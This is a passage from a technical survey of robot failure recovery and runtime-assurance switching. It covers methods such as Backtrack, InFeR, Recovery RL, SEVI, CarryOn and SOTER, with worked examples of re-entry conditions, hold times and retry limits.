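4. The model resumes. During a cooldown, typically 50 steps, the program ignores the failure estimate so that it does not retreat again at once from the state it has just left.

The extra network adds less than 1% to the model's size. To train it, the researchers ran each model about 8,000 to 20,000 times and recorded only whether each attempt succeeded. They labelled every image from a failed attempt as a failure, including those from before anything went wrong. The network therefore predicts task failure rather than harm, so it cannot replace a safety monitor.

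Backtrack reverses the movements the arm actually made, not those the model commanded. Suppose the model commands the arm to move 5 cm forward, but the arm hits a box after 2 cm. Reversing the command would take the arm 3 cm behind where it started, possibly into something else. The program also replays the gripper's commands in reverse, so the gripper reopens if the arm retreats past the moment it grasped an object.

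The main tests used LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. The table shows the results for its longest tasks, with 2,500 attempts per model and version.

| Model | Success without Backtrack | Success with Backtrack | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 61.0% | 68.4% | 19% |
| π0-FAST | 85.3% | 92.4% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 94.7% | 96.3% | 30% |

The result for π0.5 is the least certain. On the test runs that were not used to choose the settings, its gain was 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.6.

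A retreat can also spoil an attempt that would have succeeded. If the model succeeds in a share S of attempts and fails in a share F, and the program rescues a share c of the failures but spoils a share b of the successes, the success rate changes by

c·F − b·S.

On one of the shorter LIBERO sets, π0.5 already succeeded 99.2% of the time. Turning 1% of those successes into failures would lower the success rate by 0.99 percentage points, more than the 0.8 points that rescuing every failure would add. Across the three shorter sets, the measured changes in success rate ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1.

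False alarms matter more as the policy improves. Landeg and Tambe tested the failure predictor for π0.5 on 2,772 recorded attempts, of which 135 had failed. With a threshold of 0.99, it flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes, or about 108 correct alarms and 53 false ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share of failures flagged to 96%, but produced about 130 correct alarms and 161 false ones.

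One setting, a threshold of 0.9 with adaptive retreats of up to 150 steps, clearly reduced the success rate of π0.5 on the long tasks, by 1.9 points. A fixed retreat of 50 steps at the same threshold raised it by 0.8 points. This difference suggests that frequent long retreats used up the time available. Each attempt had 1,040 steps and allowed three retreats, so retreats of 150 steps could take up to 43% of the attempt.

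On MetaWorld, a second simulated benchmark with a different robot, SmolVLA succeeded in 72.3% of attempts by itself. All twelve settings of Backtrack raised this rate, by 2.4 to 5.2 percentage points. In a separate test, the simulator reset the arm directly to its earlier position instead of moving it there, which increased the gain from 2.8 to 5.7 points. Moving the arm back therefore loses about half of the possible benefit, because the movement is imprecise, takes time, or both. The researchers have not tested Backtrack on a physical robot, where friction and loose joints could make the retreat less precise.

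An unchanged model may do better on a second try because the arm returns only approximately to its earlier position, because the scene has changed, or because some models choose partly at random among possible actions. The experiments do not separate these possible causes. A deterministic model would fail again if the retreat restored the scene exactly.

### Turning away from the unfamiliar part of a scene

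A mobile robot can often recover by looking in another direction. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, choose the recovery movement according to which part of the camera image is unfamiliar. They retrain a navigation policy so that it compresses each image into a list of numbers, each with a mean μ and a variance σ². The training pushes the means towards 0 and the variances towards 1, while preserving the information the policy needs to steer. Unfamiliar images tend to break this pattern. Their novelty score is the sum over the whole list of

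½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A number that fits the pattern exactly adds nothing to the score, while one with a mean of 3 and a variance of 1 adds 4.5. The group set the alarm threshold using ordinary driving data reserved for calibration, so training the system requires no examples of failure.

When the score exceeds the threshold, the program identifies which regions of the image contributed most. If they are on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise it backtracks by replaying its recent commands in reverse. The policy resumes when the score returns to normal. If the score is not back to normal after a set number of attempts, the robot halts and asks for help.

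The group tested this on Spot, a four-legged robot, with 20 trials for each kind of problem. For comparison, they ran a version that detected unfamiliar images equally well but chose its movements at random.

| Problem | Correct response | Success with InFeR | Success with random movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera images go black | Ask for help | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | Ask for help | 95% | 75% |
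| Blocked path with a way out nearby | Recover | 75% | 55% |
| Moving obstacle suddenly close | Recover | 85% | 55% |

With only 20 trials per row, any one of these differences could be chance. But over all 80 trials, InFeR succeeded 71 times and random movement 57 times, which is unlikely to be luck. In half of the trials the robot was supposed to give up, so the overall success rate reflects its ability to recognise hopeless situations as much as its ability to escape from the others. The robot took an average of 11.3 s to ask for help in a dead end, and 2.2 s to recover from a moving obstacle.

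Most failures occurred on blocked paths, where the program sometimes highlighted the wrong part of the image and steered the robot back into the place it had just left. Wang, Loo and Hsu suggest adding a memory of earlier attempts. The robot completed a 300 m route through a cluttered plaza and a park without human help, recovering three times.

### Pausing, shifting or starting again

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tried three responses to abnormal camera images, starting with the least disruptive. Their robot arm used a wrist camera and a policy trained in simulation to reach a door handle. A monitor compared each camera image with 3,700 images from normal operation and raised an alarm if even the closest one was too different. The arm then paused for 4 to 5 s. If the image still looked abnormal, the arm moved about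 2 cm in a random direction. If that also failed, it returned to a starting position similar to 45 earlier positions from which the policy had succeeded, and began again.

The group disturbed 20 trials, for example by covering the handle with a hand or starting the arm where it could not see the handle. The policy alone failed every time. With the monitor and the three responses, it succeeded in 15 trials (75%), but with only 20 trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 51% and 91%.

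| Response | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 |
| Small random movement | 45 | 3 |
| New starting position | 42 | 9 |

Some of these recoveries began with false alarms, often because the arm's own movement had blurred the image. In a test on 467 images, the monitor reportedly detected 82% of the abnormal ones, but 26% of its alarms were false, which is about 28 false alarms in 371 normal images. The monitor checked 15 images a second, so this rate would mean about one false alarm a second, although in practice blurred images come in bursts. A recovery from a false alarm may count as a success even though the policy would have continued without trouble.

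The figures show that starting again was the most useful response, but not that pausing is useless. The arm tried the less demanding responses first, so it moved to a new starting position only when those had failed. The improvement from 0% also depends on the disturbances the testers chose. In 25 undisturbed trials, the same policy succeeded 64% of the time without recovery. With recovery, most of the remaining failures happened because the monitor missed a problem and the arm hit the handle.

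The result was more modest in a second experiment, where a general-purpose policy called Octo had to put an artificial apple into a bowl while the testers covered the camera, shook the bowl or turned it upside down. Recovery raised success from 12 to 15 of 25 trials (48% to 60%), a difference that could easily be chance. Octo succeeded in only 56% of trials without any disturbance, which limits what recovery can achieve, since it only returns the policy to familiar conditions.

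### Policies trained to recover

Retracing a path or returning to a starting position is a fixed manoeuvre. A robot can also learn how to recover. Later work in this area builds on Recovery RL, a method that Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, designed to make trial-and-error learning safer. It uses one policy for the task and another for recovery. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk Q of taking action a in state s:

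Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[Q(s′, a′)].

Here c is 1 if the robot is already breaking a safety rule and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, E is the average over what might happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives less weight to distant events. A violation certain to happen in n steps has a risk of γⁿ. With γ = 0.8 and a threshold of 0.2, for example, the recovery policy would take control seven steps before a certain violation, since 0.8⁷ is about 0.21.

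The critic estimates the risk of every action the task policy proposes. If the risk is above the threshold, the robot instead executes an action from the recovery policy, which has learned to choose actions the critic rates as low-risk. The task policy regains control as soon as it proposes an acceptable action, even if that is one step later. The critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded data that includes rule violations, then continue learning while the robot works.

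The task policy also has to learn from the recoveries. If its training data from them included only the recovery policy's actions, it would not learn that its own dangerous proposals led to no progress. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore train it as if its proposal had caused what happened next. They report that Recovery RL balanced task successes against violations 2 to 20 times more efficiently than the next best method in simulation, and three times more efficiently on a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles.

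The method depends heavily on the critic, which can be confidently wrong about situations it has rarely seen. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, add an estimate of the critic's own uncertainty. Their critic outputs the quantities ν, α and β along with the risk, and calculates its uncertainty as

β / (ν(α − 1)).

The quantity ν represents the amount of supporting evidence. With β = 1 and α = 2, raising ν from 2 to 20 lowers the uncertainty from 0.5 to 0.05. The recovery policy takes over if either the risk or the uncertainty reaches its threshold, and the task policy resumes only when both are below their thresholds. On a task where a robot arm plugs in a USB connector, the uncertainty threshold was 0.45, so an uncertainty of 0.5 would trigger a recovery but 0.05 would not.

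The recovery policy learned from people steering the robot out of near-failures by remote control, with 200 demonstrations for the USB task. The task policy then trained on the physical robot in three sessions of three hours each. SEVI averaged 15 unsafe events per session and reached a final success rate of 83%. A version based on Recovery RL, with the same recovery policy but no uncertainty estimate, averaged 35 unsafe events and reached 68%. Training without recovery averaged 56 unsafe events and reached 71%. SEVI provides no guarantee, and early in training the robot sometimes switched repeatedly between the two policies.

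In *Recovery Chaining*, Vats, Jha and colleagues (2024) trained a recovery policy to choose when to hand back control and to which controller. They first recorded failures in simulation, such as a box hitting a shelf. Starting from these failures, the policy could either make a small movement or hand over to one of several normal controllers. It received a reward only if the task succeeded after the handover. This directly tests whether the normal controllers can finish the task from there, whereas other methods hand back control when the situation looks safe or familiar.

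In simulation, the recovery policy raised success from 70% to 90% on picking up and placing a small loaf of bread, from 51% to 83% on putting a box on a shelf, and from 38% to 57% when the shelf was cluttered. A rival method that learned in advance which states were suitable for returning control to the normal controller reached 76%, 56% and 43%. The difference comes partly from handovers that nobody had planned. After a box slipped in the gripper, the policy learned to move it deep into the shelf and then call the normal placing controller, which straightened the box by pushing it against the back wall. A rule that allowed handovers only from familiar states would have prevented this, because the normal controller had never started from inside the shelf.

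On a physical arm, the recovery worked in 14 of 15 trials with a box, a mustard bottle and a can, but engineers had designed the normal controllers by hand. Using the method with a policy that relies on camera images would also require a simulator that produces realistic images. Otherwise, the policy might succeed in simulation and fail on the robot.

### Retreating, checking and resuming

*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a small retreat before a collision with a longer recovery after a failure, both using a frozen vision-language-action model. Before the robot moves, a program predicts where the next five actions (a quarter of a second of movement) will take the gripper and anything it is holding. The robot executes the actions before the first one that would bring it too close to an obstacle, and never executes the rest. If even the first action is too close, the robot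 retreats briefly upwards and away from the obstacle, then checks again with fresh images.

In 900 simulated attempts with a model already trained for safety, the check reduced the share with a safety violation from 52.6% to 6.1%. The share that succeeded without a violation hardly changed, from 25.3% to 25.6%, so most of the attempts in which the check prevented a violation ended safely but without finishing the task. On a physical robot with one added obstacle, the model alone never completed the task without contact in 20 attempts, but with the check it did so every time.

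The longer recovery deals with dropped objects. A vision-language model monitors the task and flags when it has failed. The robot then moves its arm to a position with a good view, finds the object again and grasps it. It measures how wide the gripper is open to check that it is holding something, carries the object close to its destination and measures again. If both checks pass, the normal model resumes from there.

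If a check fails, the arm tries to return to an earlier position and opens its gripper. The learned controller then resumes, even if the arm never reached that position. This is harmless in a simulator, but a robot in a workplace should stay stopped if it has not reached the position, because something is still wrong.

Recovery success rose from 13% to 80% in tests where the simulator took the object out of the gripper and moved it by 12 cm. The model alone completed 26 of 200 attempts, and adding the basic recovery raised this to 58. A language model then studied some of the failures and revised the recovery program, and the robot repeated only the failed attempts. It solved 83 of the remaining 142, and after another revision it solved 19 of the last 59. The 80% is therefore the share of attempts that succeeded in at least one of three rounds.

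Some of this gain would have come from repetition alone. If every attempt had an independent 29% chance of success, three tries without any revision would solve 64% of cases. But the first revision solved 58% of the cases where the basic version had failed, which suggests that the revision itself helped. A test on the physical robot supports this. When a person took the object from the gripper and put it down elsewhere, the model alone succeeded in 3 of 20 trials, the basic recovery in 9, and a revised version in 18. The revised version grasped 2 cm lower and could try up to three times.

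### What going back cannot fix

Returning a robot to an earlier position does not undo its changes to its surroundings. Thananjeyan and colleagues give the example of a robot that tips over a carton of milk in a fridge. Reversing the arm leaves the spilled milk for a person to wipe up. Landeg and Tambe acknowledge that Backtrack does not put displaced objects back and that the retreating arm may push them further. For example, a gripper that has caught a cable would pull it along.

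In the CarryOn experiments, a 12 cm displacement made the unaided model fail in 87% of attempts, and moving the arm back would not have returned the object. A robot that can find and grasp the object again may still succeed. If the object is broken or its contents have spilled, there may be no task left to resume, as with the missing pallet, so the recovery should check for this before the learned policy takes over again.

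Another objection is that the way back may no longer be clear, which also applies to reversing on the fallback ladder. InFeR's three cameras cover 140° in total, so they don't cover the area behind the robot as it reverses. InFeR also replays commands rather than the movements the robot actually made, so if its feet or wheels slipped on the way in, the reversed commands will take it somewhere slightly different. Retracing a path therefore needs the same obstacle check and guaranteed stop as any other first movement after a halt. If the way back is blocked, the robot can still wait, or turn in place if it has room.

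A learned recovery policy can also encounter situations outside its training distribution. Near-failures are rare and varied, so its training data is usually limited. SEVI checks the task policy's proposed action for risk and uncertainty, but not the recovery action that replaces it. In the USB task, the critic detected 82% of unsafe attempts, but only 57% after unfamiliar objects were added and the cables were rearranged. The recovery policy had learned from the same critic's risk estimates, so one wrong estimate could both delay the recovery and steer it in the wrong direction.

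A recovery policy, like the learned falling controller, cannot replace the safe controller, and the switching rule should check the recovery policy's actions too. A fixed manoeuvre such as retracing a path is easier to check because engineers know in advance what the robot will try to do, but it cannot pick up a dropped cup. If neither the recovery policy nor a fixed manoeuvre makes the scene familiar again, the robot should stay under the safe controller and ask for help.

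## Deciding when the learned controller may take over again

A robot that has stopped, re-localised and found a situation its policy can handle still needs a rule for when to hand control back to the learned controller. Switching to the safe controller by mistake usually only delays the robot, but handing control back by mistake puts an unproved program in charge of a robot that has just had a problem. The safe controller must therefore be able to take over again before the robot leaves the safe set.

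### SOTER's switching rule

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *SOTER*, proposed a rule for drones with a proof that covers switching in both directions. It uses a safe set S, a re-entry set E inside S, and a decision period Δ. Let Reach(s, t) be the set of all states the robot could get to from state s within time t, whatever commands the learned controller sent. Every Δ seconds, the switching rule reads the current state s and does one of three things:

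1. If the safe controller is in charge and s is in E, the rule hands control to the learned controller.
2. If the learned controller is in charge and Reach(s, 2Δ) contains any state outside S, the rule hands control to the safe controller.
3. Otherwise, it changes nothing.

The design must meet five conditions:

1. The rule runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers issue new commands at least that often.
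2. Both controllers send their commands to the same parts of the robot.
3. From any state in S, the safe controller keeps the robot in S forever.
4. From any state in S, the safe controller brings the robot into E within a finite time and keeps it there for at least Δ.
5. From any state in E, the robot stays in S for 2Δ, whatever the learned controller does.

To check these conditions, designers only need to know which commands the learned controller could send, not how good it is. A badly trained network can therefore make the robot slow, but it cannot take the robot out of the safe set as long as the conditions hold.

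### A robot approaching a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall. Its rule runs every 0.1 s, it can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², and it has no other delays. At 1 m/s it needs 0.25 m to brake, so any gap of at least 0.25 m is in the safe set.

The re-entry set must allow for 0.2 s of the worst possible driving, which here means full acceleration towards the wall. In that time the robot speeds up to 1.4 m/s and covers 0.24 m. Braking from 1.4 m/s takes another 0.49 m, so the robot needs a gap of 0.73 m. If a is both the acceleration and the braking deceleration, the gap required for re-entry at speed v is

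v²/(2a) + 4vΔ + 4aΔ².

| Decision period Δ (s) | Gap for re-entry at 1 m/s (m) | Gap for re-entry at standstill (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 1.37 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 4.25 | 2.00 |

The braking distance at 1 m/s is 0.25 m in every row. The rest of the gap allows for the time in which the learned controller can act unchecked, so a slow switching rule keeps the safe controller in use over much more of the floor.

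The look-ahead has to be 2Δ because the rule may take one period to detect the danger and the safe controller may take another to act. Suppose the learned controller resumes at 1 m/s, 0.73 m from the wall, and accelerates. When the rule next runs, the robot is moving at 1.2 m/s with 0.62 m left, so the rule switches to the safe controller, which may take up to 0.1 s to send its first command. If it takes the full 0.1 s, the robot is then moving at 1.4 m/s with 0.49 m left, which is exactly its braking distance. With a look-ahead of only Δ, the rule would have allowed re-entry at 0.47 m, and the robot would have hit the wall at about 1 m/s.

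### Why the robot stays in the safe set

The proof shows that one statement is true every time the rule runs. If the safe controller is in charge, the robot is in S. If the learned controller is in charge, the robot cannot leave S within the next Δ, whatever it does. There are four cases:

1. The safe controller keeps control. It never leaves S, so the statement remains true.
2. The safe controller hands over to the learned one. The robot is in E and will stay in S for at least 2Δ. The rule runs again after Δ, with another Δ in reserve.
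3. The learned controller keeps control. The check has just shown that the robot cannot leave S within 2Δ, so there is again a reserve of Δ at the next run.
4. The learned controller loses control. At the previous run the robot had at least 2Δ before it could leave S, and only Δ has passed. The safe controller acts within the remaining Δ, while the robot is still in S, and keeps it there.

A robot that starts in S under its safe controller therefore never leaves S.

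The condition that the safe controller reaches E ensures only that the learned controller eventually gets control back, and the proof does not need it. A safe controller that can only brake may not meet this condition. If the robot stops 0.05 m from the wall, it is outside the re-entry set, which starts at 0.08 m for a stationary robot, and braking cannot move it back. The safe controller must be able to reverse, or a person must move the robot. Recovery may also take too long for the traffic in an aisle, and this theorem is not enough to prove that it will finish by a deadline.

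### What SOTER's tests showed

Desai and colleagues tested SOTER on simulated and real drones. With the untrusted controller alone, a drone took 10 s on average to fly between four points, but it sometimes flew into obstacles. It took 24 s with the safe controller alone and 14 s when switching between the two. Switching therefore avoided about 70% of the time that the safe controller added.

The group also simulated 104 hours of flight, covering about 1,500 km. The untrusted controller was in control more than 96% of the time. The safe controllers took over 109 times, each time avoiding a potential failure, but the drone also crashed 34 times, about once every three hours. In every crash, the switching rule had correctly selected the safe controller, but the computer did not run it in time. This broke the first condition, so the theorem no longer applied. Desai and colleagues believe that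 a real-time operating system, which guarantees when each program runs, would prevent such crashes, but they left testing this for later.

The drone's environment was also easy, with no wind and only fixed obstacles that the software knew in advance. More importantly for a robot that has been lost, SOTER assumes that the estimate of the robot's state is accurate. Adding a 0.2 m margin for pose error would raise the gap at 1 m/s from 0.73 m to 0.93 m, but it would not cover the larger error from a false match. If the warehouse robot takes its distance to the end of the aisle from the map and its estimated pose is off by one 2.5 m bay, the rule may place the robot well inside the re-entry set when it is about to hit the wall.

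### Separate conditions for leaving and returning

Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved a more general rule for unmanned aircraft using PVS, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The learned controller runs while a condition M holds, and the safe controller runs while a condition N holds. To prove an aircraft safe, its designers must show four things:

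1. The aircraft starts in a safe state in which M holds or the safe controller can take over.
2. While the learned controller runs, with M checked at least every τ seconds, the aircraft stays safe. Whenever M fails, the safe controller can take over.
3. From any state where it can take over, the safe controller keeps the aircraft safe.
4. Whenever N stops holding, M holds.

The last requirement rules out a return that would immediately trigger another switch. Otherwise, designers can choose N to suit the hazard.

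In one of the group's examples, a drone meets another aircraft head-on and moves sideways to let it pass. The drone must keep a distance D and can accelerate sideways at A, and neither aircraft flies faster than V. The drone switches to the safe controller when the approaching aircraft comes within D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)). The learned controller may resume once the other aircraft is more than D behind. With D = 10 m, A = 5 m/s², V = 10 m/s and τ = 0.1 s, the safe controller takes over when the other aircraft is 52 m ahead and gives control back once it is more than 10 m behind. Control therefore returns when the cause of the alarm has passed, which is a better test than whether the alarm has stopped.

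Slagel and colleagues also provide a rule for proving that the aircraft can return to a state where M holds. Such a proof shows that at least one possible course of events leads there, which is weaker than SOTER's condition that every course does.

### Predicting what the learned controller will do

SOTER guarantees the learned controller only 0.1 s of uninterrupted control after re-entry, because it allows for the worst commands that controller could give. Guaranteeing a full second in the same way would require 2.42 m of clear space in front of a stationary robot instead of 0.08 m. Some designers therefore predict what the learned controller will actually do.

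In Neural Simplex, Phan and colleagues simulate the learned controller for T time steps from the current state and return control to it only if the simulation contains no switch to the safe controller. For their rover, they used a simpler test that returns control once the state is at least ε from the switching boundary. They found that the exact values of T and ε made little difference. A poor choice causes more switching but does not make the robot unsafe, because the rule for switching to the safe controller still checks every action.

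To retrain the learned controller during the recovery, the software gets an action from it at each step without executing it, simulates the result one step ahead, and applies a large penalty if the action would have taken the robot out of the safe set. Phan and colleagues chose not to train the learned controller on the safe controller's actions because it would then learn to drive just as cautiously.

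An experiment with a simulated inverted pendulum supports the use of penalties. Each controller trained for a million steps and then ran from 1,000 random starting states. Controllers trained with penalties never proposed an action from which the safe controller could not recover, while those trained on the safe controller's replacement actions proposed one in every run. The experiment tested initial training rather than retraining during a recovery, but the same penalties apply in both.

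Retraining the controller before re-entry produces a different network from the one that engineers tested. Their earlier results no longer show how well it does its job, and the safety proof does not cover this. The simulation also has to include the cause of the problem. If plastic film hangs across the aisle but is missing from the simulator, the simulator will predict a smooth return however badly the robot reacts to the film.

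*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar prediction to train four-legged robots. A recovery controller takes over when the robot enters a "trigger set" of states close to a fall. It returns control only if a simplified model of the robot's motion predicts that the learned controller will keep the robot out of the trigger set for a chosen number of steps. If control returned as soon as the robot left the set, the learned controller might walk it straight back in.

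In simulation, the robots fell 48.6% less often on average than with rival methods. The real robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes of training, which included walking with its feet close together and balancing on two legs. That is a good result for training, but four falls would still mean about one every half hour. The group's theorem, which assumes linear dynamics, limits how much model errors can reduce task performance but does not limit the number of falls.

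### Learning the switching rule

A rule that never lets the robot leave the safe set can be too cautious. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two harmless states. The untrusted controller moves the system back and forth between them forever, but the safe controller would cause harm if it took over in the second state. A rule that always keeps the safe controller available must therefore keep the system in the first state and never use the untrusted controller, although using it all the time would be harmless.

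The group trains a switching rule by reinforcement learning instead. The rule earns up to r points per step for using the untrusted controller, and each step into the future counts γ times as much as the one before. All possible rewards together are then worth at most r/(1 − γ). Entering a harmful state costs

r/(γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where n is the number of states. If a rule that depends only on the current state ever leads to harm, it does so in fewer than n steps, because otherwise it would repeat a state and go round in a circle. The penalty, even after discounting, therefore outweighs every reward. If the best rule has a total of zero or more, it must be safe.

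In practice, Miller and colleagues replaced n with the length of a training run. With γ = 0.995 and 400 steps, the penalty for entering a harmful state is about 1,485 times the reward for one step. But the theorem applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find. The group therefore tested the networks during training and selected from those that had stayed safe.

The selected rules stayed safe in all the tests with simulated cars and aircraft. They often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than two look-ahead methods did, although one of those methods used it more in two of the five scenarios. The look-ahead methods sometimes allowed collisions, but in most scenarios they checked only for harmful states and not for exits from the safe set. Those collisions are therefore not evidence against SOTER, which Miller and colleagues classify as safe but not optimal. For a robot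 near people, a learned switching rule gives up the main advantage of the architecture, because the component that guards against an unproved network is then an unproved network too.

### Rapid switching

Returning control too readily can make the two controllers alternate several times a second. Suppose the robot from the wall example stands still 0.11 m from the wall, and its learned controller always accelerates forward. The robot is in the re-entry set, so the learned controller takes over. After 0.1 s the rule switches back to the safe controller, and the robot brakes to a halt at 0.09 m. It is still in the re-entry set, so this repeats and the robot stops at 0.07 m. The rule has switched four times in 0.3 s, and the robot is stuck. If the safe controller could reverse, the switching would start again each time the robot had backed away far enough.

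Each of these switches is safe according to SOTER's theorem, but the jerks wear out brakes and motors and can shift a load. A policy that plans half a second of movement at a time also never finishes a planned movement. Desai and colleagues used the same boundary for leaving and returning in their obstacle-avoidance tests, so the system could switch back after a single period.

Rapid switching can also prevent a robot from ever finishing its task. If the learned controller gains 0.3 m towards the goal each time and the safe controller then reverses by 0.5 m, the robot loses 0.2 m per cycle. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) treats such losses as debts. Its method tracks an energy-like quantity that a learned action may increase before the recovery takes control, and requires the system to offset the increase. If the system does so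 and every learned and recovery interval ends in finite time, it switches only finitely often and reaches its goal.

The simplest way to prevent repeated switching is to set a stricter threshold for returning to the learned controller than for leaving it, as a thermostat does when it turns the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C. SOTER's battery module, for example, lands the drone when the worst possible discharge over the next 2Δ could leave too little charge for a landing, and allows normal flight again only above 85% charge. The drone has to recharge in between, so it cannot alternate between landing and flying.

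*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. The learned controller drives as long as at least one of several safe controllers could still bring the robot back. After losing control, it regains it only once the robot's sideways error e and heading error θ lie inside a much smaller ellipse. Suppose the ellipse is (e/0.4)² + (θ/0.3)² ≤ 1, with e in metres and θ in radians. To add a margin, the designers replace the 1 with a smaller number α. With α = 0.5, a robot with no heading error must be within 0.28 m of the path instead of 0.4 m.

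Jäger and colleagues argue that this test makes a fixed waiting time unnecessary, because every error inside the ellipse shrinks under the safe controller. The learned controller doesn't guarantee this and could steer the robot straight out again. The robot would then have to cross the space between the two boundaries before the next switch, which slows the switching back and forth but does not end it. The decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the robot's control period.

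### How long the conditions must hold

A hold time is a period for which the re-entry criteria must stay satisfied without a break. *ELEVATE* (Liu, Corcodel and Zhao, 2026) used hold times on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, which was fitted with an arm and props itself against a wall to reach high objects. A coding agent trained most of the controllers and wrote the conditions for switching between them. These switches were between learned controllers during normal work, not recoveries from an alarm, but a re-entry can use the same mechanism.

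| Handover | Conditions | Hold time |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to rearing up | Wall 0.12–0.20 m ahead, angle to it within 0.10 rad, body stopped, arm folded | 1.0 s |
| Rearing up to reaching | Joint speeds below 1.5 rad/s | 0.5 s |
| Reaching to climbing down | Arm folded and inactive, stance held, joint speeds below 1.5 rad/s | 0.5 s |
| Climbing down to walking | Tilt at most 0.20 rad, joint speeds below 1.0 rad/s | 0.3 s |

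If a condition fails, the current controller keeps running. In one of 50 simulated attempts to put an object on a rack, the robot's heading drifted just outside the limit. The software blocked the switch, and the robot failed the task but ended the attempt in a stable position, standing on the floor with the object in its gripper.

The real robot took a bottle from a rack in 18 of 20 attempts. In both failures, the bottle slipped out of the gripper as the robot came down from the wall. The conditions in the table cover the robot's posture and speed but not its grip, so a robot can satisfy all of them and still drop its load. The experiments did not test the hold times separately, so they do not show that 0.3 to 1.0 s is the right range.

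Hold times reduce the effect of random errors. Suppose a monitor wrongly reads "clear" 20% of the time while a hazard is present. If the errors are independent, the chance that five readings in a row are all wrong is 0.2⁵, or 0.00032. If the errors are fully correlated, the chance is still 20%. For example, if a camera has frozen on an old picture of an empty aisle, the monitor will keep reading "clear" however long the hold time is.

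Most real monitors make some errors that persist across readings and some that are independent. If, on 5% of occasions, a dirty lens makes every reading wrong, and the remaining errors are independent, even a very long hold time cannot reduce the risk below 5%. Designers can reduce it further only with a different kind of evidence, such as a laser scan to check the camera.

The 0.00032 figure also applies to only one set of five readings. A robot that waits in front of a hazard for a minute takes 600 readings at 0.1 s intervals, so the monitor has many chances to be wrong five times in a row. Longer hold times make this less likely but delay a safe return. The table assumes that errors are independent and that the monitor correctly reads "clear" 95% of the time once the hazard has gone.

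| Hold time | Readings in a row | Chance of a wrong release within a minute | Average wait once the hazard has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 | 14% | 0.6 s |
| 1 s | 10 | 0.005% | 1.3 s |
| 5 s | 50 | Negligible | 24 s |

Lengthening the wait from 0.5 to 1 s is clearly worthwhile here. A 5 s wait would keep the robot standing still for 24 s on average, because each false alarm restarts the count.

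### Re-entry checks in driving software

The documentation for Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, lists similar checks. To start autonomous driving, the vehicle must be within 1.5 m of the planned path, within 0.524 rad (30°) of its direction and within 10 m/s of the commanded speed, and its acceleration must also be within limits. To complete the change to autonomous driving, the heading must be within 0.262 rad (15°) and the speed within 2 m/s for 0.1 s. If this takes more than 10 s, the change counts as failed. Until the change is complete, the previous operator remains responsible and the software limits sudden braking and steering. Autoware's *Operation mode* explains that the software may be unable to guarantee safety during a change, for instance if the vehicle is driving too fast.

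By default, however, the checks for starting are off. The vehicle must then be stationary to start autonomous driving, but it doesn't have to meet any of the limits. Even when the checks are on, a second default setting lets a stationary vehicle start if it fails them, so an engineer has to change both settings to make the checks apply after a stop.

The default makes sense for a car starting a trip with a person watching, but it is a poor rule for re-entry after a recovery, when the robot is usually stationary and the reason for its stop may still be there. Even with every check on, the limits compare the vehicle with its planned path, so if the pose estimate is wrong, the vehicle may appear to be on the path when it is in the next lane.

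### Retry limits and latching

Some problems recur every time the learned controller resumes. A retry limit stops the robot from repeating the same failed re-entry indefinitely. Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack had a similar limit of three retreats per attempt. If each re-entry has a 1% risk of harm, the total risk is about 3% over three tries and 63% over a hundred.

The count of stops should reset only when the robot has made progress, for example once it has driven 10 m past the place where it stopped. If the count resets after a fixed time, a robot that fails once every few minutes will never reach the limit. Designers should also count stops by place and cause. It is normal for a robot in a busy aisle to stop for three different pedestrians, but if it stops three times at the same sheet of film, the policy cannot handle it.

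Once the robot reaches the limit, it should latch and wait for a person. Latching prevents rapid switching completely, but it leaves the aisle blocked. The robot should also latch at the first alarm if it cannot tell whether the cause has gone. After a collision, its sensors may not detect a bent wheel or a person underneath. If a brake has failed, a good reading a minute later does not show that anyone has repaired it. Machine standards and vehicle law also require a person's approval in some cases.

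### A checklist for re-entry

The rules so far test different things. SOTER's re-entry set shows that the safe controller can take over again, but not that the learned controller can do its job. When a camera image is familiar, the policy is probably competent, though the pose estimate could still be wrong. A designer should therefore require separate evidence on four points, because in a single combined score a very good pose estimate could make up for a hazard that is still present.

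| Evidence about | What the warehouse robot should show | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's state | It is in the re-entry set, its brakes work, its load is stable, and the safe controller is running on time | The robot has stopped |
| Its pose | A fresh scan and a rack label agree, no other bay fits both, and the sideways error is within its limit | A high matching score |
| The policy's competence | The current images are familiar, old actions are gone, and the policy's new proposals pass the safety check for the whole hold time without the robot executing them | Success in earlier tests |
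| The cause of the alarm | A sensor that did not share the original fault shows that the cause has gone, or a checked plan avoids it | The alarm has stopped |

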